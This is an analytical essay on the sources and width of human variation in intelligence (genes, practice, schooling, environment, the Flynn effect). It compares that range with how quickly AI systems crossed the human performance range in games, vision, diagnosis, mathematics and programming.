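Among the people researchers can study, the two formulas differ by only a point, which a noisy test would struggle to detect. At 60 SD, the first gives an IQ of 1,000 and the second gives the average. A curve like the second would arise if many variants adjust the same quantity, such as how easily nerve cells fire. The first few changes in the right direction would help, but a thousand could overshoot the best level. Defenders of gene editing reply that most pairs of variants probably affect different quantities, so a moderate number of edits would rarely overshoot. This is a good argument for a moderate number of edits, but it gives less support to changing all 10,000 variants.

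Another objection is that a variant can be linked to test scores without affecting them. It may lie close to a variant that does affect them, or correlate with family background, so changing it would do nothing. Better data can reduce this problem, and Hsu's argument requires only that enough causal variants exist, whether or not anyone has found them.

IQ also stops having a clear meaning this far above average. A score ranks someone against other people, and on a bell curve only about one person in a billion is 6 SD or more above average. No test could distinguish 30 SD from 40, and nobody can say what problems someone at either level could solve.

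The broken-parts explanation makes the extrapolation even more doubtful. If the worse versions are mostly defects, someone without any would have an intact human brain. How well that brain would think depends on its design, and nobody can work that out by adding up the harm defects do in people who each have about a thousand of them.

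## How practice, schooling and surroundings contribute to the spread

Whatever genes people inherit, they still have to learn chess, algebra and most of the words in a vocabulary test. They may perform differently because they learn at different speeds or because they have had different chances to learn. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler distinguishes the ability to learn from the ability to perform. He points out that we call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems.

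In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Barnett questions whether chess shows that people differ greatly in intelligence. Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, would easily beat him, but Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly played at all. It would be fairer to compare Carlsen with people who have practised as much as he has.

Barnett offered two versions of his claim. One is that people with the same background and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. The other is that most people could learn whatever the best people can, if they really tried. The second could be true even if the first is false, since someone might need ten times as long to learn calculus and still learn it. More than a year later, he settled on a weaker claim, that learning rates are very unequal but less so than people's performance on tasks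 they have learned.

Another commenter suspected the opposite, because expert plumbers all seem about equally competent and differ mainly in how long they took to become experts. Barnett replied that plumbing, unlike chess, may have a low skill ceiling. If so, slow learners can catch up in tasks with a ceiling but may never do so in tasks where there is always more to learn.

### How much learning rates differ

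Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues reported in 2023 that learning rates are surprisingly similar. They analysed 27 sets of data, mostly from teaching software, with a model that gives each student a starting level and a learning rate:

log odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × earlier practice opportunities

Students in the lower half started at about 55% correct and those in the upper half at about 75%. That is a gap of 0.9 in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A typical student gained about 0.1 in log odds per practice opportunity, so a student who started at 55% would need about nine extra opportunities to catch up.

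Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found the same pattern in more than 15,000 users of mathematics software made by their employer. Their figures imply that a student at the 75th percentile for learning rate improved 4% to 30% faster per practice opportunity than one at the 25th, depending on the topic. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) also reports nearly parallel learning curves in general chemistry.

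These estimates are less reliable than one would expect from such large samples. When researchers refitted the model to Koedinger's 27 data sets using a different selection of each student's practice, the estimated variation in learning rates rose by a median of 118%. Another selection made it several times larger, while the variation in starting levels barely changed. The model also measures practice in opportunities rather than minutes, so a student who takes twice as long over each problem can have the same learning rate as a faster one.

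*Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (2020) reports on 36 people who took an online course in Python. The fastest went through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. Faster learners also tended to program better afterwards, with a correlation of 0.79 between learning speed and programming skill.

The kind of learning may also matter. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (2025) found no stable differences in how fast people learned movement sequences without trying to, though the same people differed reliably in working memory and processing speed. Perhaps people improve at similar rates through repetition, but differ more when they have to follow an explanation or keep several new ideas in mind. That would support Barnett's weaker claim, but not his original one.

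### How much practice explains

If people learn at similar rates, differences in practice should explain most differences in skill. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and two co-authors argued for roughly this in 1993. They studied deliberate practice, meaning activities designed specifically to improve performance, and found that the best young violinists had averaged about 10,000 hours of practice alone by early adulthood, thousands more than less accomplished groups. They concluded that amounts of practice can "largely" account for differences in ultimate performance, as quoted in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020).

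Practice improves performance. In one experiment, a student who could repeat 7 random digits could repeat 79 after more than 200 hours of training. But improvement within one person doesn't explain why performance differs between people.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 88 studies, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald estimated how much of the variance in performance goes with deliberate practice:

| Field | Share of variance | Equivalent correlation |
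|---|---|---|
| Games | 24% | 0.49 |
| Music | 23% | 0.48 |
| Sports | 20% | 0.45 |
| Education | 5% | 0.22 |
| Professions | 1% | 0.10 |
| All fields | 14% | 0.37 |

Errors in people's memories of how much they practised lower these figures. In an earlier analysis, correcting for such errors raised the share of variance explained by practice to 34% for chess and 30% for music, which still leaves most of it unexplained. Members of a Buenos Aires chess club reported needing between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice to reach master level, a nearly eightfold difference.

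Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the meta-analysis because they did not meet his criteria for deliberate practice. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019) objects that the meta-analysis defined deliberate practice more broadly than the 1993 paper did. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* reports that, with stricter criteria, practice accounts for more than 50% of the variance after correction for error. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had previously cited several of the rejected studies as evidence for his own view and had changed his mind about whether a teacher must design the practice.

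Ericsson was right that the type of practice matters. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) followed 44,213 players on Chess.com, who spent more than 90% of their time playing games. Activities closer to deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement for the time spent. Counting all hours equally will therefore understate how much practice explains. But the players chose how to train, and those who chose to study may have been more motivated or quicker to learn.

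### When people practise what they are good at

A correlation between practice and skill doesn't measure the effect of practice if talented people practise more. Suppose that talent, practice and skill each have an SD of 1, and that

skill = 0.4 × talent + 0.4 × practice + other influences

If talent and practice each have a standardised effect of 0.4 on skill, correlate at 0.5 with each other, and are unrelated to the other influences, then practice correlates with skill at 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6. Practice therefore seems to explain 36% of the variance in skill, but its own contribution is only 0.4², or 16%. Talent contributes another 16%, and the correlation between the two adds a further 16% (2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5). That last part cannot be assigned to either talent or practice, because it would disappear if talented people stopped practising more than others.

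*Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players score half a standard deviation higher on tests of cognitive ability than people who don't play, and that stronger players score higher than weaker ones. Chess training seems to do little for other abilities, so a more likely explanation is that able people take up the game and stay with it. ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* describes research by Vaci and colleagues that tracked 90 Austrian players. Intelligence and practice both helped players gain and keep their skill, as Neuroscience News' *Researchers investigate how important intelligence and practice are in chess* explains, and the more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice.

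Identical twins allow a better test, because they have the same genes and grew up in the same home. Miriam Mosing and colleagues studied more than 10,000 Swedish twins in 2014. When one identical twin had practised music more than the other, that twin was no better at telling apart pitches, melodies and rhythms. So practice doesn't seem to improve the ear, and people with a good ear probably practise more. The tests didn't measure how well anyone played an instrument, which practice does improve.

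### How top performers developed

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews data on 34,839 adult top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and leading chess players. It reports that outstanding young performers and outstanding adult performers are mostly different people, with an overlap of just over 10%.

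Early success in sport is an excellent sign, even though few athletes compete internationally both as juniors and as adults. Of athletes who compete internationally as juniors, 18% later do so as adults, and 28% of adult internationals had done so as juniors. So of 1,000 junior internationals, 180 succeed as adults, and they make up 28% of about 643 adult internationals. The two groups contain 1,463 different people, of whom 180, or 12%, belong to both. Junior internationals have about 49 times the odds of other young athletes of reaching the adult level, but the others are so numerous that they supply most of the adult internationals.

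More surprisingly, the very best adults had started later or progressed more slowly than those just below them. World-class athletes had started their main sport later than national-class athletes, practised it less and spent more time on other sports. Nobel laureates had progressed more slowly early on than scientists who won only national awards. Chess players who ranked in the top three at any time in a recent ten-year period were, on average, rated 48 points higher than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but had been rated 62 points lower at age 14. The chess comparison includes only 24 players.

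Güllich and colleagues suggest that trying several disciplines helps people find the one that suits them and makes them better learners. The geneticist Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), thinks the pattern comes from studying only the elite. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports this with simulations and with data from chess and athletics, in which the patterns depended heavily on who remained in the sample.

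Suppose 1,000 young athletes are junior stars and 10,000 are not. Of the stars, 100 become world-class and 300 national-class. Of the others, 200 become world-class and 900 national-class, but 600 of the 900 quit because they have no junior record to attract funding. Among the adults still competing, a third of the world-class athletes were junior stars (100 of 300), compared with half of the national-class ones (300 of 600). Early success therefore looks like a handicap, even though the stars were five times as likely as the others to become world-class.

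Without the 600 dropouts, only a quarter of national-class athletes would have been stars, and early success would correctly appear to be an advantage. Selecting people on adult performance alone would normally weaken the link between early and adult success without reversing it, so the critics still have to show that similar dropout happens in each field. Until they do, both explanations remain possible, and it would be too early to advise young violinists to practise less.

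### Schooling

People who spend longer at school score higher on IQ tests, but children who score higher also tend to stay at school longer. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob used only studies designed to separate the two:

| Design | Comparison | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier test | People who had similar scores before some of them stayed at school longer | 1.2 |
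| Policy change | People who left school before and after a reform that made them stay longer | 2.1 |
| Entry date | Children of nearly the same age who fell on either side of the cut-off for starting school | 5.2 |

The average across all the studies was 3.4 points. The entry-date figure is probably higher than the lasting benefit, because those studies test children soon after the extra year, and the children who started later will get that year too. The other two designs mostly tested adults. A lasting gain of one or two points per year seems a reasonable estimate.

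In 2022, Nicholas Judd and colleagues studied whether some children benefit more from schooling than others. They compared American children aged 9 to 11 who were close in age but had different amounts of schooling. More schooling raised test scores by about the same amount for richer and poorer children, and for children with high and low genetic scores for cognition. An extra year of school for everyone would therefore raise the average without narrowing the gaps between these groups.

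Unequal schooling widens the differences in IQ scores. If years of education have an SD of 2.5 and each year adds 2 points, schooling by itself produces an SD of 5 points. That is a variance of 25 out of a total of 225, or about 11%. The share is larger if people who would have scored well anyway get more schooling.

Schooling may improve particular skills more than *g*. In a 2015 study, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. After they controlled for the score at 11, the data best fit a model in which education directly raised scores on some of the later tests without raising *g*.

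### Homes and early harms

Adoption changes nearly everything about a child's surroundings at once. In 2015, Kenneth Kendler and colleagues studied 436 sets of Swedish brothers in which the biological parents raised at least one brother and adoptive parents raised another. At about 18, the adopted brothers scored 4.4 IQ points higher on average. The adoptive parents were usually better educated, and the advantage grew with the difference in education between the two homes.

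Some surroundings damage the brain directly. In 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children and found that those with 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about 7 IQ points lower than those with 2.4, after adjusting for factors such as the mother's IQ. More than half of the loss occurred below 10 micrograms, a level that officials had considered acceptable.

A lack of iodine before birth can do more harm, because the body needs iodine to make the hormones that guide brain development. American companies began adding iodine to salt in 1924. James Feyrer and colleagues estimated in 2017 that this raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population with the least iodine. The estimate is indirect, since they inferred scores from whether the army assigned recruits to its air force during the Second World War, which took men with higher test scores.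 Mild deficiency seems to matter much less. A trial in India and Thailand, also published in 2017, gave iodine to mildly deficient pregnant women and found no effect on their children's development.

How much such a harm adds to the spread depends on how many people it affects. If a quarter of the population loses 15 points, this adds a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 × 15², or about 42, which is 19% of the total variance of 225. If only 1% lose 15 points, it adds about 2, or 1% of the total. These harms also leave parts broken, though mutations don't cause them.

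### The Flynn effect

Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade during the twentieth century in many countries. The rise is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, a political scientist who documented it in the 1980s. It usually doesn't show up in reported scores because test publishers reset the average to 100 with each new version.

Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, measured the rise in scores across generations in two ways, using 1,187 twins from the Louisville area of Kentucky who were tested between 1957 and 1999, at ages 7 to 15. Among children who took the same version of the test, scores were about 3 points higher for each decade later they were born. When a new version appeared, scores fell, because the publisher had compared the children with a more recent and stronger sample. The versions came out in 1949, 1974 and 1991, and the two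 changes lowered general ability scores by about 11 points in total. That is about 2.6 points per decade, close to the first figure.

If the surroundings had simply raised *g*, each subtest should have risen in proportion to its loading on *g*. Eight of the eleven did not:

| Subtest | Gain in IQ points per decade | Difference from what its loading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (copying symbols at speed) | 5.2 | +3.3 |
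| Picture Arrangement | 4.5 | +3.2 |
| Similarities | 3.6 | −1.1 |
| Information | 2.0 | −1.9 |
| Vocabulary | 1.1 | −3.3 |

Vocabulary usually has one of the highest loadings on *g*, yet vocabulary scores rose so little that chance could explain the gain. This counts against the idea that improved surroundings act only through a single general cause, and fits more easily with models in which many separate abilities can rise by different amounts. The evidence has weaknesses, however. A model with one general factor fitted the eleven subtests poorly, and Giangrande and colleagues assumed without checking that the subtests measured the same thing throughout. A vocabulary test, for example, could become harder because some of its words fell out of use.

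Arthur Jensen called gains of this kind "hollow" if they did not reflect *g*. Giangrande and colleagues answer that the harm from iodine deficiency doesn't follow *g* loadings exactly either, and nobody calls that harm hollow. Their reply is convincing for particular skills, because a generation that is better at abstract puzzles has made a real gain, whether or not it is better at everything.

The rise in IQ scores has slowed or reversed in some countries since the 1990s. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that Norway's rise and later fall both appear among brothers from the same families. Neither trend can therefore be explained mainly by changes in which families have more children and the genetic changes that would follow.

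### High heritability and rising scores

Scores can rise this quickly even if intelligence is highly heritable. Two generations can differ for the same reason as Lewontin's two plots of seed, which had similar genes but different soil. Suppose heritability is 0.64, so that genes account for 144 of the 225 points of variance in IQ and everything else accounts for 81. If better surroundings add 18 points to every child's score, the variance does not change and heritability is still 0.64.

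The size of the rise is harder to explain. The non-genetic influences have an SD of √81, or 9 points. At 3 points per decade, scores rise by 18 points in 60 years, or 2 of those SDs. If the influences that changed over time are the same ones that make children of one generation differ, the average child at the end would have better surroundings than about 98% of children at the start. Surroundings did improve, but probably not by that much in every respect that affects test scores.

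### The Dickens–Flynn model

In 2001, the economist William Dickens and Flynn proposed a solution and illustrated it with basketball. A boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his classmates enjoys the game more, so he plays more. He gets better, makes the school team and receives professional coaching. His small initial advantage has led him into surroundings that make it much larger.

A simplified version of their model needs one equation, with each score measured in IQ points above or below average:

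next year's score = *G* + *b* × this year's score + luck

*G* is the direct effect of a person's genes, which is the same every year. The number *b* is how strongly people's surroundings reflect their current ability, for example through the books they choose or the class their school puts them in. Luck is different each year. Ignoring luck, the score settles where it equals *G* + *b* × score, which gives:

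long-run score = *G* / (1 − *b*)

If *b* is 0.75, genes that directly add 3 points end up adding 12. The effect of a lucky event fades. If a wonderful teacher adds 5 points for one year, 3.75 remain the next year and only about 1.2 after five. The model can therefore explain why gains from preschool programmes often fade when the programmes end.

Suppose the direct effects of genes have an SD of 3 points and each year's luck has an SD of just under 6. In the long run, genes contribute a variance of 144 (an SD of 12) and accumulated luck contributes 81, as before. Heritability is therefore 0.64 in adults. If all children start at the average, it is only about 0.2 after the first year, when genes account for 9 of about 44 points of variance. The numbers were chosen to give the adult figure, but the increase with age follows from the model, and twin studies show a similar increase.

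The Flynn effect then requires a much smaller change in surroundings. If new surroundings give everyone an extra 4.5 points each year and stay that way, the average eventually rises by 4 × 4.5, or 18 points. That yearly gain is about three-quarters of an SD of yearly luck, rather than 2 SDs.

Dickens and Flynn add that people also respond to one another's abilities. When television made basketball popular, more people played, the standard rose, and each player had to improve to keep up. If surroundings also add 0.1 times the population's average score, a change that affects everybody is multiplied by 1 / (1 − 0.85), or about 6.7, so an initial 2.7 points raises the average by 18. Differences between people are still multiplied by only 4, because the average affects everyone equally.

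David Rowe and Joseph Rodgers objected in 2002 that under such a model the spread of scores should have grown as the average rose, and they did not think it had. If everyone's surroundings improved by the same amount, the spread would stay the same. But if modern life also made it easier for people to find surroundings that match their abilities, raising *b* from 0.75 to 0.8, the genetic SD would grow from 12 points to 15.

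A more serious problem is that nobody has measured *b* for intelligence. A value of 0.75 is high, and it requires surroundings to affect a broad range of abilities. Practising basketball improves a person's basketball, but practising chess does little for other kinds of thinking. Years of school, reading and demanding work might have the broad effect that the model requires. The schooling studies offer some support for this, but a gain of a few points per year is not enough to establish it.

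### Why the split between genes and surroundings breaks down

If the model is even partly right, some of what twin studies attribute to genes also depends on surroundings. In the example, heritability is 0.64, but the direct effects of genes have a variance of only 9, or 4% of the total. The other 135 points of genetic variance depend on both the genes and the surroundings that people with those genes tend to get. If every child had the same books, teachers and friends, the genetic SD would fall from 12 points to 3.

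Comparing siblings doesn't remove the part of a genetic effect that works through practice. If one of two sisters inherits variants that make reading slightly easier, and she reads more as a result, the gain from her reading counts as a direct genetic effect, even though it would shrink if her library closed. The mutualism model has a similar loop, but in that model one ability strengthens another within the same person.

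If schools sorted pupils more strictly by ability and raised *b* from 0.75 to 0.8, heritability in the example would rise from 0.64 to 0.70. A twin study would then attribute more of the variance to genes, even though the schools had caused the increase.

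## How wide the human range is, and how long AI has taken to cross it

Knowing why people differ doesn't tell us how much they differ. IQ scores only rank people, so measuring the size of the differences requires tasks scored in units of their own, and the result still depends on the unit.

### Ratios between the best and the worst

The American psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed the standard IQ test, collected such measurements in a 1935 book. He went through about ninety studies of human bodies and abilities. For each one he took the second and the 999th person out of every 1,000 and divided the higher result by the lower. Leaving out the first and the last person reduced the influence of errors and freak cases. William Stephenson's review of *The Range of Human Capacities*, as the book is called, lists some of the ratios:

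| Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning test | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than most of us believe. But some of his scales have no true zero, so the ratios he calculated on them depend on where the scale starts. He gave a ratio of 2.30 for IQ, and the ratio for body temperature would be below 1.01 if he had counted from absolute zero.

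Stephenson agreed that the human range is narrower than people imagine, but thought Wechsler could easily have found larger ratios for mental abilities. On an intelligence test for applicants to University College London, scores near the bottom were about 50 and scores near the top about 400, a ratio of 8. Stephenson expected a longer test to widen the gap. It would increase the difference between scores but not necessarily the ratio, since someone who works eight times as fast as another person would still score eight times as high. He was right, though, that a broad enough sample could produce a ratio in the hundreds, because the ratio grows without limit as the lowest score approaches zero. AI Impacts notes that people in a coma fail at almost any task, so if they count, the human range on most tasks extends down to complete failure.

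How wide the range looks also depends on whether we count successes or failures. In one image recognition test, a typical untrained person was right 81% of the time and a trained person about 95%. The trained person was right only 1.2 times as often as the untrained person, but made about a quarter as many errors.

### Small advantages that multiply

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley studied how many papers and patents researchers produced, and found that the most productive people in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as many as the least productive. Zener (1968) describes a typical set of Shockley's results in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, which makes the ratio there infinite.

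*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* explains his model of how such gaps arise. To publish a paper, a researcher must clear eight hurdles, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, writing adequately and persisting through revisions. If the chances of clearing each hurdle multiply, someone who is 50% more likely to clear each one will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). A tenfold gap requires only a 33% advantage at each hurdle, since 1.33⁸ is about 10.

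People could therefore differ only slightly in every ability and still differ greatly in what they produce. Wechsler similarly attributed genius to a slight superiority that leads to vast differences in results. But some of Shockley's hurdles test determination more than thinking. Early success also brings money and collaborators, which lead to further success and could produce equally large gaps. Shockley's figures are good evidence of a wide range in scientific output but much weaker evidence of a wide range in intelligence.

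The claim that the best programmers are ten times as productive as the worst is more doubtful. It goes back to a 1960s experiment with 12 experienced programmers, in which the slowest took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug the same program. However, they worked under different conditions and in different programming languages, so ability accounted for only part of the gap. In 1999 the computer scientist Lutz Prechelt combined data from many experiments and found that the slowest quarter of programmers typically took only a few times as long as the fastest quarter. Comparing quarters is fairer than comparing two individuals, one of whom may have had a bad day. But short experiments leave out large projects, which a weak programmer might never finish.

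### Odds in chess, and tasks that only the best can do

Chess ratings use the Elo system, which converts a gap in rating into odds. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, then:

stronger player's expected points / weaker player's expected points = 10^(d / 400)

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives beginners a rating of around 800 and lists Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 as the highest rating anyone had reached. A gap of 2,000 points corresponds to odds of 100,000 to 1 in favor of the stronger player. These odds are extrapolated from games between more closely matched players, not measured directly. If eleven players were each rated 200 points above the next, each would score about 76% against the player just below, which is odds of 3.16 to 1. Multiplying those odds across the ten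 gaps gives 100,000 to 1.

So the human range in chess is enormous when measured by the odds of winning, but those odds depend on the game as well as the players. If dice decided some of the moves, the same two people would have much more even chances, although neither would be any better or worse at thinking ahead.

Listing tasks that an ordinary person can't do at all, such as discovering general relativity, doesn't show that the human range is wide. However narrow the range is, someone can always find a task that the best person can do and the rest can't. Only the record holder might clear a high-jump bar set at the world record, yet Wechsler's ratio for the high jump is only about 2. The many zeros on the Putnam are weak evidence for the same reason. It would be more informative to measure how much an ordinary person could contribute to physics or mathematics after years of training,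 but nobody has done so.

### Monkeys, chimpanzees and people on one task

The narrow-band argument compares the human range with the distance between people and other animals. To measure both in the same unit, researchers have to give people and animals the same task. Strong, Drash and Hedges did this in 1968 with a version of the oddity problem, in which the learner picks the object that differs from the others. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn it, chimpanzees 1,310, four- to six-year-old children 760, and the best-performing people 138.

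The children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best people, and the monkeys needed 1.9 times as many as the children. The absolute differences are similar, at 622 trials between the best people and the children and 710 between the children and the monkeys. By either measure, the range among people is large compared with the gap between the children and the monkeys.

The evidence is thin, though. Thomas and Frost (1983) describe an earlier experiment using the same kind of problem, in which apes needed 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060. The slowest monkey needed more than twice as many trials as the fastest, a larger ratio than that between monkeys and children in 1968. The apes also learned faster than the 1968 children, so the procedure must matter a great deal. Comparing young children with the best people also mixes differences in age with differences in ability. A task that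 a monkey can learn leaves out language and algebra, the kinds of thinking in which people are furthest ahead of animals.

### How long AI took to cross the range

AI provides another measuring rod, the number of years that engineers needed to get a machine from one human level to another. This is close to what a forecaster wants to know. The older records mostly come from AI Impacts, whose researchers dated both ends of the human range for several tasks:

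| Task | Start of the range | End of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Rating above any human's, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Better than the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| Diabetic eye disease | Just below specialists, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | 20 |
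| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The dates of a crossing depend on how its start and end are defined. In draughts, the crossing starts with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television and that could beat novices. It ends with the program Chinook, which drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* takes these draws to mean that Chinook was close to the best player, though it never beat Tinsley at his peak. The data are somewhat unreliable, but an estimate of at least 33 years for the crossing seems safe.

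In chess, AI Impacts uses 2006 as the year AI finished crossing the human range. It doesn't use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. The start date is less certain because it comes from a graph with no sources. But the upper part of the range alone took a long time to cross. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the best program on a Swedish rating list had 1,631 points in 1984, and that programs had passed the human level by 2005.

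How long AI took to cross the human range in Go depends on where the count starts. In 1997 a program beat an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Scott Alexander cited this as a case of sudden progress. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) starts with programs that were already better than beginners in 1987, which makes the crossing longer than 30 years. Both accounts are accurate, because programs took decades to go from beginner to strong amateur and then, with a new method, only a few years to reach the top.

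The dates are less certain for StarCraft, a computer game in which players command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases the start date on private conversations with programmers. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a player who had finished around 13th in that year's professional standings, so AI was still some way from the top of the human range.

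ImageNet is a large collection of pictures, and the task is to name what a picture shows within five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses the median of five people, whose scores ranged from 74% to 89%, as the untrained level. For the trained level, it uses the better of two people who had studied the categories, with an error rate of 5.1%. Even if the range started at the weakest of the five, AI would still have crossed it in less than five years, because the best program of 2010 got only 72%. However, nobody practises naming ImageNet pictures for 10,000 hours. If people trained for it as they do for chess, the best might do much better, and the range would be wider.

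AI was slow to take even the last step to specialist level in diagnosing diabetic eye disease from photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that 14 specialists caught 82% of cases on average and cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first known program, from 1996, caught 88% but cleared only 84%. Google's 2016 program caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, about level with the specialists. Johnson describes this as taking around ten years, but the two programs are twenty years apart. Since the 1996 program was already near the specialists' level, machines must have passed the level of an untrained person either very quickly or without anyone recording it.

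Draughts, chess and Go are evidence for a wide human range, at least if width means years of work, and so is the slow last step in eye disease. StarCraft is weaker evidence for the same view. ImageNet is evidence for a narrow range, especially since computer vision had taken at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, whereas the first complete chess program was already about as good as a beginner. But the chess comparison is biased towards the wide-range view, because nobody tried to build a program that played chess at the level of an animal such as a mouse. The chess record also leaves out the earlier work of inventing computers and programming them to follow rules.

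Chess also supports Yudkowsky's view that the best people are nowhere near the limit of what is possible. Programs gained about 43 rating points a year while they crossed the human range, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best program was rated 3,558. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because programs get their ratings largely from games against other programs, but they show no sign of a slowdown at the human maximum.

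### Mathematics and programming in the 2020s

Those records are now history, and AI has crossed the range much faster in two areas that matter more than games.

| Date | Step in mathematics |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | An OpenAI system solves 55% of a set of school word problems; a small group of children aged 9 to 12 solved 60% |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind systems reach the silver-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad |
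| July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach the gold-medal standard, solving five of the six problems |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model settles the Erdős unit distance conjecture |
| September 2026 | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases 706 significant results at once |
| November 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis |

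The steps from May 2026 onwards come from Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which mathematicians use to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day, and The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) reported that it had passed.

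In about five years, AI therefore went from the level of schoolchildren to a result that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years. Going from a gifted teenager's level to the Riemann hypothesis took 16 months. Experts did not expect this. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Even here, the starting date is debatable. In 1964, Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT solved some algebra word problems in English. Counting from then, the crossing took more than sixty years. But STUDENT could handle only sentences in a few fixed patterns, so 2021 is a better date for the first system with anything like a child's range of school mathematics.

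The point at which AI finishes crossing the human range is also unclear. Solving one famous problem doesn't show that AI is better than the best mathematicians at choosing questions or building theories, and Alpöge also worked on the proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a 900-page draft proof without using AI, and other mathematicians are still checking it. But an AI that contributes to results at this level is far above the middle of the human range.

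The programming contest website Codeforces rates contestants with a system like the one used in chess. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had a rating of 392 in March 2023, below about 95% of human contestants. In December 2024 it reported a rating of about 2,700 for o3, above 99.8% of them. The gain of about 2,300 points took 21 months and was slightly more than chess programs gained in 49 years. The two rating systems cover different groups of players, but a given gap in rating means roughly the same odds of the higher-rated player winning in both.

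Contest problems take people minutes or hours, and real software projects take much longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Its estimates were a few seconds for the best model of 2020, about five minutes for the best of 2023 and about an hour for the best of early 2025. By December 2026, the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These times have risen very quickly, but on their own they don't show where the models fall within the human range, because a beginner might need a month for a task that takes an expert a day.

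Mathematics and contest programming favour the narrow-band argument's forecast, though five years and 21 months are both longer than Bostrom's "few moments". They are weaker evidence for its premise that people are nearly alike, because AI can also cross a wide range quickly if it improves fast enough, and companies have spent far more on language models than anyone ever spent on draughts. The human ranges in chess and contest programming are about equally wide in rating points, but AI took 28 times as long to cross the one in chess.

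### Explanations for the slow crossings

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander tried to reconcile the slow crossings with the similarity of human brains. He considered three explanations besides harmful mutations.

One explanation is that human brains are not built for chess. The brain performs fast, complicated calculations whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it manages only a couple of operations per second. People who are bad at chess may be using a similarly slow workaround. Chess masters, who often report simply seeing patterns on the board,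 may have found a way to use the brain's underlying computing power.

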